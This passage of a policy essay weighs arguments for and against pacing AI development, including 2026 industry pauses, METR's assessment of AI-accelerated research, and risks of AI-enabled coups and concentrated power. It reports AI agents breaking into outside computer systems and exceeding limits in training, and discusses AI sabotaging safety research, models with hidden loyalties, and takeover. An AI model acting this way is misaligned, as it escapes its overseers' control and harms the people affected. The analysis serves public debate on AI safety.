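A halt would still deprive researchers of information about abilities that no existing model has. To find out how much this matters, they could check whether the worst problems they discovered in this year's models were also in last year's. If most were already there and nobody had had time to find them, more time would help. If they appear only in the newest models, Barnett is right that a halt would leave people studying the wrong systems.

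Very fast progress can also break the feedback loop. If AI went from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in under a year, as Greenblatt thinks it might, developers would learn how one system fails only after they had replaced it with a very different one.

### Stored-up chips

The second argument against slowing down is that AI development could jump ahead once the slowdown ends. Suppose the computing power used in the largest training run quadruples each year. If governments halted these runs for two years while factories kept making chips, the first run after the halt could be 16 times as large as the last one before it. People in the field call the unused capacity an overhang. Developers could skip several models of intermediate size that they would have built without the halt, and people would lose the chance to learn from each one.

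*Let's think about slowing down AI*, an earlier AI Impacts essay by Grace, includes two versions of this among the reasons people give for thinking that speed is safer. One is that faster work makes progress smoother. The other is that speeding up now might force slower progress later, presumably because developers would already have used up the easy gains.

A sudden jump in model size after a two-year halt is a real danger, but it would at most take developers to where they would have been without the halt. That assumes they kept buying as many chips as they otherwise would have. They would have missed the intermediate models and gained two more years with the old ones. They probably wouldn't catch up completely, because companies that can't sell better models have less reason to buy chips. A rule could also limit how quickly training runs grow after the halt. If runs could only double in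 size every six months, reaching 16 times the old size would take another two years.

So the overhang is a strong objection to a pause that ends suddenly, but a weak one to a steady speed limit. Accelerationists can answer that political pauses often end that way, for instance when a new government repeals them.

If the overhang theory is right, the first model after a halt should improve on its predecessor by as much as several ordinary generations combined. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 is too short to test this. If training runs grow fourfold a year, they grow only about 17% in six weeks.

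Ideas, like chips, can accumulate during a slowdown. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic was continuing smaller-scale research during its delay, and that this would recover part of the lost time. Whether a delay provides a lasting margin of safety therefore depends partly on what the company's other researchers do in the meantime.

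### When only the careful stop

A third objection is that the developers who agree to slow down will be the ones who least need to. Suppose a careful company's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 20% chance. If the careful company has a 70% chance of finishing its system first, the overall risk is 13%. If a delay cuts that 70% to 50%, the company would have to reduce its own system's risk from 10% to 6% to keep the overall risk at 13%.

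A commenter under Belrose's essay who favoured slowing down conceded that a halt by one company or country isn't credible without assurances and would probably do little about the wider race. They also wrote that nobody could monitor an immediate temporary pause.

This mechanism is easier to check than the others because rivals release products in public. They may overtake a company that slows down, which would confirm the objection, or adopt its precautions, which would make everyone safer. Amodei is betting on the second result. As one way to bring it about, he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

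Mowshowitz is unconvinced, and points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set this example, which encourages others to race too. He considers even Anthropic's standards inadequate, so he thinks the example isn't worth the racing it encourages. Mowshowitz favors caution, but an accelerationist could also use his objection against companies that call for restraint while trying to stay ahead.

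### Two years at the right moment

Greenblatt's proposal is meant to avoid all three problems. His two-year halt would begin once AI can do all the work relevant to safety, and it would stop only general improvements in AI. Governments would impose it only if AI looked likely to go from automating its own research to vastly surpassing humans in less than about two and a half years.

Without a halt, he expects that once AI can do all AI research, people might have only a few months before they had to hand safety work over to it. During those months, companies might put 7% of their effort into safety. A halt would give them about ten times as long, and he imagines that they would spend 70% of their effort on safety. With ten times as long and ten times the share of effort, they would do roughly a hundred times as much safety work.

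Estimates of how much a hundredfold increase helps are guesses. If each tenfold increase cut the risk by 30%, a hundredfold increase would cut it by about half. With 20% cuts, the total would be a little over a third. These are close to Greenblatt's two estimates. Barnett's view would follow if each tenfold increase cut the risk by only 1%, perhaps because AI becomes safe through experience in ordinary use, which extra researchers can't supply.

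The halt itself accounts for only one of the two tenfold increases in this calculation. The other comes from moving people and computers to safety work, which a company could do without stopping. An accelerationist who opposes any halt could still support that. If a tenfold increase cuts risk by 30%, tripling the safety share from 7% to 21% would cut it by about 16%. Progress on capabilities would slow somewhat because fewer people would be working on it, but the change would not require a law or a treaty.

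Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7% to 75%, depending on how hard people try to prevent it. The 75% figure applies if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. This wide range suggests that he considers the overall effort more important than any particular length of delay.

The timing of a halt matters more than its length because researchers can achieve more at some times than at others. If AI assistants made safety researchers ten times as productive, a halt of about ten weeks with those assistants would yield as much work as a two-year halt before they existed. Researchers could also learn more during a later halt because they would have more dangerous systems to examine. Governments may also agree to a halt more easily once more people have seen evidence of the danger.

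But waiting to halt until AI can do safety research is risky, because AI that capable may also be able to sabotage the research. Safety work is often harder to check than work on capabilities, where a developer can see whether a program runs faster. If humans still have to check every result, AI assistants save much less time, and the years gained by slowing down earlier become more valuable. Someone must also recognise the right moment to halt and act within months, while the most profitable models yet are waiting for release.

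### The summer of 2026

By August 2026 the leading companies were discussing a slowdown themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages supporting "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter that asked for the ability to deliberately pace the automation of AI research. In Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, researchers from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identified three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. They warned that slowing AI has serious downsides.

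A person can reject it by denying any one of these claims. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz noticed that opponents who say they want AI to go fast often imagine a pace much slower than the signatories expect. Some supporters also had reasons unrelated to losing control of AI. In *We Should Slow Down*, a blog post of 8 August 2026, the writer worries that sudden change will strain an already fragile society and that competition and debt are pushing companies to go too fast.

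That summer, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies responded by pausing some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

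Neither pause kept new models off the market for long. Anthropic released one on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, two days later. On 20 September another OpenAI agent went beyond its limits during training. OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools, until it had better safeguards. A week later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October.

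OpenAI's August measures were not enough to prevent the September incident, but they may still have helped, since there might have been more or worse incidents without them. The company may have needed more time, or it may have been fixing the wrong problem.

Amodei published the first part of "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the break-ins had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

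Amodei proposed three steps for pacing AI development, which he stresses doesn't mean stopping it. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to include authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spend it on alignment.

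Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis expressed support for the plan, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump refused, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which adds a little evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

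The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that since October 2025, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI assistance explained most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

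The estimate depends on which models METR includes and how it analyses them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the widest set of figures:

| What METR compared with the earlier rate | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's overall rate of improvement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's scores on the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
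| The same scores under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores for all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR says the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on harder work. Anthropic's staff guessed that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated their guess as very weak evidence.

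Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this was a drawback but said, in the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to take METR's word about the fact on which the case for pacing largely depends.

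The report makes Greenblatt's scenario of very fast progress more plausible. METR saw no clear evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next year, though it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about this several times. The report also shows how hard it would be to time a halt well. Greenblatt's proposal relies on somebody forecasting progress accurately, and even he seems to have underestimated it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

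In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risks from the models of mid-July were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Neither report settles whether faster AI research makes AI more dangerous on balance. The same assistants can speed up work on both capabilities and safety. If both went twice as fast, researchers would do as much safety work for each step in capability as before, but courts, companies and governments would have half as long to adapt. If safety work sped up less than capabilities work, it would fall behind. METR measured how fast the models were improving, but nobody has a comparable measure of how fast people are learning to control them.

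### Six weeks in winter

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed its own next model. The company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. The model's main training hadn't begun, although some headlines implied that a finished model was being held back until 2027. Separately, Anthropic was holding back general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

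Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. He still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how the company was using the delay. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and begun to replace outside software with its own. It was also revising its training data and the simulated tasks its models learn from.

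Most of the measurable work concerns security. This work matters because anyone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, and accelerationists who want America to stay ahead of China should welcome it. But protecting a model from theft is different from aligning it. The revised training data may make the next model better aligned, but nobody will know until Anthropic has trained and tested it.

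The delay is small compared with the acceleration that METR found. If Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in one, it got a year ahead of its old trend. Anthropic didn't stop all progress, but even a complete six-week stop at the new speed would have lost about twelve weeks of old-speed progress, less than a quarter of that gain.

Anthropic's other new rule may matter more in the long run. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

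A fixed wait between models slows development proportionally more when progress is fast. If a company needs a year to turn one model into the next, a wait of 75 days lengthens the cycle by about a fifth. If it needs a month, the same wait makes the cycle about three and a half times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. Accelerationists who think runaway self-improvement is a fantasy should find this rule fairly easy to accept, since it would seldom cause much delay unless runaway self-improvement happened.

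Sceptics doubt that Anthropic's delay means much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the January one. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. It kept releasing models on schedule, including two on 9 November, ten days before it sold shares to the public. It had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. The writer accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but thinks the company turned a business risk into an advertisement. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't reliably show what investors thought of the delay.

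Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, during Anthropic's delay. This is weak support for the worry that careful companies stop while others go on, because Google had surely planned the releases before it knew about the delay. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could erase a large part of any lead Anthropic has.

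### Slow is smooth

Some people support pacing AI development because they think it will speed up progress. Venkatesh Rao, a technology writer, published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* on 22 September with the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Rao (2026) adapts a saying popular with soldiers, who learn that rushing a drill makes them fumble and finish later than if they had worked steadily.

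Suppose that at full speed there is a one-in-five chance each year of an accident so bad that governments ban new models for three years. The expected loss is 0.6 years of progress for every year of work. If pacing delayed progress by three months a year but halved the chance of an accident, the expected loss would be 0.55 years, so progress would be slightly faster overall with pacing. If the chance at full speed were only one in ten, the expected loss would be 0.3 years at full speed and 0.4 with pacing, so an accelerationist should reject pacing.

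The argument therefore applies even to people who don't worry about extinction, but it assumes that accidents are fairly likely and that the public would respond severely. Incidents in OpenAI's own tests led it to suspend work more than once in the autumn, which gives the argument some support. But those suspensions were short and mostly voluntary, so they were much milder than a three-year ban.

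Accelerationists have a good reply, which is that once a government has built the institutions to pace AI, officials may use them to stop it altogether. Pacing would then cause the ban it was supposed to prevent. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made a related objection to Amodei's plan. He said Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. Like Andreessen, he fears that large companies would write the rules to keep small ones out. These objections are about who would control a slowdown, and they could be correct even if a slowdown would make AI much safer.

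### Nobody knows what January's model would have been

The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence so far, but there is nothing to compare them with. Anthropic will train one large model in January, and nobody will see the version it would have started in November. The January model's behavior therefore can't show whether the delay helped, because a model that behaves well might have done so anyway, and if it behaves badly, the earlier version might have been worse.

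Comparing companies that paused with companies that didn't would be misleading too. OpenAI paused because it had just had a serious incident. Such incidents are rare, so the following months would probably have looked better even without a pause. A company that never paused may have had safer models to begin with, or may have searched less thoroughly for problems.

The episodes do show that leading companies can delay a training run for at least six weeks without losing their investors, and can find useful security work to do in that time. This counts against the claim that researchers would have nothing to do during a pause, but not against Barnett's doubt that their work would prevent a catastrophe. Good engineers already know how to do the kind of work that Anthropic's fixes required. Mowshowitz mainly criticizes Amodei for assuming that the remaining risk is similar, and that competent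 work and moderate caution will be enough to handle it. If alignment instead needs a discovery, nobody can say how long that would take.

Anthropic could run a better test cheaply by training two small models in the same way, one on the data and tasks it had ready in November and the other on the versions it has ready in January. Outside evaluators could then give both models the same alignment tests without knowing which was which. A clear difference would show that the delay had improved safety somewhat, at least in small models. If there was no difference, Barnett's doubts would look stronger. For now, only Anthropic will judge in January whether the six weeks were enough.

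## Could fast AI cost accelerationists the freedom and open markets they want?

Le Pogam objected to pacing because he distrusted the officials who would control the off switch. Many accelerationists care about who holds power at least as much as they care about growth. They want power spread among many people and companies, and they expect fast AI to help. They could be wrong even if AI never escapes human control, because very few people may end up controlling it.

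### What accelerationists say they want

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues for competition over "top-down optimal control", partly because a central authority fails badly if the people at the top are corrupt. A footnote describes a hypothetical "archipelago of network states", small societies that have different systems of government and compete for members. In the March 2023 conversation on diyhpl.us, a speaker complained about people who would tear down the economic system and "give the keys to a few hall monitors instead".

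Andreessen declares just as clearly in his manifesto that "our enemy is corruption, regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels" (Fortune, 2023). He also lists "statism, authoritarianism, collectivism, central planning, socialism" as enemies, in a passage reposted on a forum under the title *Marc Andreessen*. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he would let companies of every size build AI as aggressively as they can, stop big companies from using government to shut out competitors, and let open-source AI spread freely.

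Not every accelerationist shares these aims. A nationalist may welcome a stronger state, and a successionist may not care who owns the companies. But someone who agrees with Andreessen or the e/acc founders would consider a future of cartels and all-powerful officials a loss, even if that future were rich.

### Nobody left to refuse

People who want to rule by force have always needed help. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back from using force, and lawmakers got inside and voted against the decree. Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it.

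Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. It would happen roughly like this:

1. Armies, ministries and companies replace people with AI because it is cheaper and works better.
2. The AI follows the orders of whoever controls it, and its designers may have given it no reason to refuse an illegal one.
3. A few people at the top of a government or an AI company also get abilities that nobody else has, such as designing weapons or breaking into computer systems, because they can use the newest models before anyone outside can.
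4. Those people can then take power without persuading soldiers or officials to join them.

They also worry that AI models could have secret loyalties. An executive could train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve customers, and that model could pass the loyalty on to later models it helped build. An army might buy one of these models without knowing about its loyalty to the executive.

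People currently provide some protection against plots because they can refuse to obey. If a plot needs 100 officers and each is 98% likely to obey, the chance that all of them obey is only about 13%. If AI reduces the number of officers needed to five, the chance rises to about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real officers watch one another and don't decide independently, but a plotter clearly gains from needing fewer people.

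None of this strictly requires AI to arrive fast. A slow government project with no competitors could be even more useful for a coup, and Davidson and his co-authors consider a single centralised project dangerous too. But speed makes things worse, because if AI speeds up its own development, whoever is slightly ahead may soon be far ahead. An army racing to deploy AI also has less time to check whom the AI obeys.

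Accelerationists reply that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. They are partly right, because an army that buys its AI from three companies is harder to subvert than one that buys from a single supplier. Davidson and his co-authors want armies to use several suppliers. But someone has to make armies do this and test the models for hidden loyalties. These rules would apply to the government's own purchases and wouldn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so even strict accelerationists could support them.

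### Nobody who needs your work

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that economies and governments serve people partly because customers and voters ask them to, and partly because they can't run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. So people do most of the producing and most of the buying, and companies have to please customers who earned their money by working.

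If AI replaced workers, much of the money they now earn would go to the owners of AI. A government could tax the AI companies and would depend less on its citizens, because it would no longer need them to staff its offices or army. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries that live off oil or minerals to neglect their people. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and technology companies offer free meals because good engineers can leave. If AI replaced those workers, governments and companies would no longer have these reasons to provide for them.

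Their best example compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries received a little over $8,000 per person each year from natural resources, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and cheap, effective drones.

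A government with its own income can neglect its people, as some oil states do, but it doesn't have to. Norway has used its oil money to build a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Researchers also disagree about how strong the resource curse is. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. But even an oil state needs people to guard its palaces and run its ministries. If AI could do those jobs, the problem would be worse than the comparison with oil suggests. As long as it can't, workers keep some of their leverage.

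To see which is happening, Drago and Laine suggest watching whether the share of government revenue from AI and the companies that use it rises towards the share that oil provides in some countries, which is about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. An accelerationist who thinks Drago and Laine are wrong could say in advance what share would be concerning.

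Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe include feedback that makes problems worse but leave out feedback that corrects them, such as people forming unions and political parties and fighting back. Accelerationists can fairly make the same objection. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies will spend their growing profits on shaping laws and public opinion, and that a state with powerful AI could put down protests before they had any effect.

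Resistance might not help accelerationists much. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligence could disrupt society before any superintelligence exists, which he calls a "social singularity", much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank by prompting customers to withdraw their money. Workers who expect to lose everything within three years have more reason to demand emergency controls than workers who have thirty years to adjust. Fast development could therefore produce the heavily regulated economy that Andreessen wants to prevent, whether or not the fears are correct.

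### When the state wants its share

Governments seldom leave a decisive weapon in private hands. After the Second World War, the American government barred private companies from owning nuclear fuel until 1964. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some kind of government project to build superintelligence.

For AI, the change would probably come in stages. Officials might first ask companies to protect their models from foreign spies, then want to vet staff and see new models before customers do. Next they might require a licence to export a model or use it for certain work. Only a few approved companies could meet all these conditions, and they would depend on the government's goodwill, so the government could direct them without owning them. It would have few companies to direct. Jedlička writes that a handful of large technology corporations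 control leading AI research, with support from investors, research organisations and government agencies. He calls this network the "tech-industrial complex", a phrase he takes from President Biden.

Accelerationists have long seen this danger. Andreessen says Biden's officials told him in 2024 that the government would allow only a few large AI companies, and reminded him that it had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War. In January 2025 Biden's administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the most powerful closed models to most countries. Trump's administration withdrew it that May.

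But the most direct intervention of early 2026 came from Trump's own administration. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and the company refused to drop its limits on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop military contractors from using its models in their work for the department. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked these measures in March, but in April an appeals court declined to suspend a parallel supply-chain-risk designation.

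The Defense Department had a reasonable case for changing suppliers. Elected governments, not companies, should decide how armies fight, and a customer who dislikes a seller's terms can go elsewhere. But officials had normally reserved the supply-chain label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and using it against an American company over a contract looks more like punishment than a purchasing decision. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, was one of the fiercest critics of the label's use.

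Anthropic kept its models and could defend itself in court, so this was not nationalisation. But it does show that a government can want fast AI without wanting free enterprise. The more useful AI becomes to soldiers, the less likely any government is to let the people who build it set their own terms. So if accelerationists succeed in speeding up AI, their companies may become too important for governments to leave alone.

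Accelerationists have one encouraging precedent. The American government treated strong encryption as a weapon until 1996 and controlled its export, and in 1993 it proposed a chip for telephones that would let officials listen in. Programmers published their code anyway, companies protested that they were losing sales, and by 2000 the government had given up most of the controls. But frontier AI needs data centres, which officials can find and license much more easily than the home computers that could run encryption software.

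### Bronze or iron?

Drago and Laine repeat an argument from political science about how weapons changed ancient societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite with chariots had bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to equip large armies of foot soldiers, and power spread as a result. Accelerationists who support open models are betting that AI, like iron, will be available to enough people to spread power.

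*Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, from Andreessen's firm a16z, explains that open-source software lets anyone use, study, modify and share it with few restrictions. Many models that people call open source are only open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and alter them, but their makers often keep the training data private.

The bet has gone well so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average only about three months behind the best closed ones. A company can't easily charge monopoly prices, or keep an ability to itself for long, if others will soon give away something nearly as good. Even Drago recommends open-source AI as one of his remedies, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*.

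However, a three-month gap is small only while progress is fairly slow. If AI sped up research tenfold, as in the scenario that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old speed. Open developers would speed up too, but they would have older AI assistants than the leading companies. So the faster progress that accelerationists want could weaken the open developers they rely on as a counterweight to those companies.

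Frontier models are also very expensive to make. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had more than doubled each year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on computing infrastructure, as Drago and Laine note. Very few companies or governments can spend that much. Owning a copy of a model isn't enough to compete with them, because someone who runs it on one computer has far less power than a company that runs a million copies.

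Companies can also stop publishing their models. Meta was once the leading Western publisher of open-weight models, but in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said it would have to be careful about what it released. Many of the best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. That is awkward for Andreessen, who wants Western AI to dominate the world, according to The Decoder. An American government that shared his aims could fund open models, as it has long funded open scientific research, but he would have to accept a larger role for the state.

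AI is widely available to use, but relatively few people can build it. Open models already protect customers from high prices, but they would do much less to protect citizens from a government with a huge data centre and an army of drones.

### Living on shares

Accelerationists instead answer that people who lose their wages can own the companies that replace them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people might stay rich even if almost no income went to workers, because they could live on investments, government payments or both.

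There could be enough money to replace the wages lost to AI. Suppose wages are 60% of national income today, and AI makes the economy five times larger but reduces wages to nothing. Replacing today's wages in full would take 12% of the new income. If the economy only doubled, it would take 30%. Faster growth makes lost wages easier to replace, which is a point in the accelerationists' favour.

The richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, and the poorest half own about 1%. A market in which AI did all the work would not change this by itself, because people with no wages can't save up to buy shares. Someone, probably the government, would have to give them shares or money. Andreessen objects in his manifesto that a universal basic income would reduce people to "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". If he is right, and AI leaves most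 people without work, he has to choose between having the government support millions of people and letting them go hungry.

He doesn't expect to face this choice, because he thinks technology will keep raising wages. But accelerationists who do expect full automation could take shares more seriously than payments, because a share is property, which a government can't take away as easily as it can cut a benefit. Norway's fund shows that a country can save a windfall for everyone, though it's an imperfect model because the state owns it.

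Norway also had time to build its fund. It found its first large oil field in 1969, set up the fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. Drago and Laine stress that Norway had a working democracy and honest officials before it found oil. They cite a study showing that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Rich democracies may therefore do well out of AI too, but a country that had to build such a fund in three years would have a harder job than Norway.

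Kulveit and colleagues think people could become rich and powerless at once, even with generous shares. Companies would sell mostly to other companies run by AI, and people would receive an income without influencing what the economy made. Retired people are a good counterexample, because they don't work but still own a lot of property, vote in large numbers and get politicians to protect their pensions. However, they live among workers and soldiers who expect to retire one day, and nobody knows whether votes and property would be enough to protect people if there were no human workers or soldiers.

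### Who gains from the rules?

Accelerationists also reply that regulation itself concentrates power, as Andreessen argues in his complaint about bootleggers. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he told a podcast (Fortune, 2023). Licensing frontier AI could also leave officials with a few companies that are easy to control, which would make both a cartel and a coup easier.

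This is a strong argument against licensing but a weak one against regulation in general. A law that applied only to companies spending more than a billion dollars on a model would cost a start-up nothing. A law against price-fixing or buying up competitors would help start-ups, and Andreessen has little basis for objecting to it on principle, since the manifesto lists monopolies and cartels among its enemies. Companies can also form a cartel without help from regulators if only a handful of them can afford the data centres. People who want open markets should judge each rule by whether it makes entry easier or harder for new companies.

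### Buterin's other kind of acceleration

Vitalik Buterin shares most of the aims that Andreessen and the e/acc founders state, but he doubts that general acceleration will achieve them. His alternative, d/acc, would speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. He often cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people govern themselves without a powerful protector. If people can easily defend themselves, they don't need the strong central government that they might otherwise accept out of fear of attack.

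Vitalik Buterin's 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" gives examples of protective technology from several fields. Better masks, air filters, vaccines and ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs would protect people from engineered diseases. Secure software, and mathematical proofs that a program has no hidden faults, would protect them from hackers. Tools such as Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to misleading posts, would protect them from lies without a censor. Local power supplies and satellite internet would help communities get through a war or disaster.

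In "d/acc: one year later", published in January 2025, Buterin also explains what measures he would accept to slow AI. He would start with legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI that causes harm. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause damage, which would give many people a reason to improve their security. If liability weren't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

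Large AI machines would contain a chip that let them run only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. At least one of them would have no military links. Each approval would apply to every machine at once, so no official could switch off one company's or country's machines and spare another's. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

Two objections to Buterin's plan follow from the e/acc founders' *Notes*. One is that nobody can know in advance which technologies will turn out to be defensive. Russia has used drones to attack Ukraine, which has used them to defend itself. Someone could use vaccine research to make a worse virus. The founders would let the market discover what each invention is good for. They are right about many technologies, but not all. It is hard to see how anyone could use air-cleaning technology as a weapon, for example. Buterin's plan can also speed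 up clearly defensive technologies without banning others, so it interferes with the market much less than a licensing scheme would.

Their objection to the pause is stronger. A system that needs three signatures a week depends on a few people at the top, which is the kind of central control the *Notes* warn against. Buterin's all-or-nothing approval prevents favouritism but gives each body a veto. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing in a given year, the chance of a mistaken worldwide halt would be about 14%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut that to under 1%, but would let two bodies overrule a third that had noticed a real danger.

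An accelerationist can reject the pause and still adopt the rest of d/acc, since air filters and secure software need no world authority. Someone who fears the state has a particular reason to pay for them early, because a government is most likely to take control of AI after a frightening attack or epidemic, which these defenses might prevent.

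## What have accelerationists won in US politics, and has it lasted?

Since January 2025 the US president has agreed with accelerationists about most AI rules, though he doesn't call himself one. They have gained a lot from the White House, but they still don't have the thing they have asked for most often, a federal law that overrides state AI laws (known as preemption).

### What a president can do alone

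On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump cancelled Biden's order on reporting safety tests, which had lasted less than fifteen months. In the AI Action Plan that July, the White House advised federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules before giving that state money for AI. These policy wins came quickly because a president can cancel an order without a vote, but the next president will be able to do the same.

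Trump's officials have also wavered. In the spring of 2026, previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears that attackers would exploit security holes much faster. By early May the administration was reportedly considering a rule that would make companies get government clearance before releasing some advanced models. Kevin Hassett, one of the president's chief economic advisers, compared the idea to how the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Such a rule would have gone much further than the reporting duty Trump had cancelled.

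On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a milder accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves, and no court can enforce the accord. Accelerationists who oppose only laws lost nothing by it, but those who also oppose agreements between companies to limit AI had less reason to welcome it.

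### The states carried on

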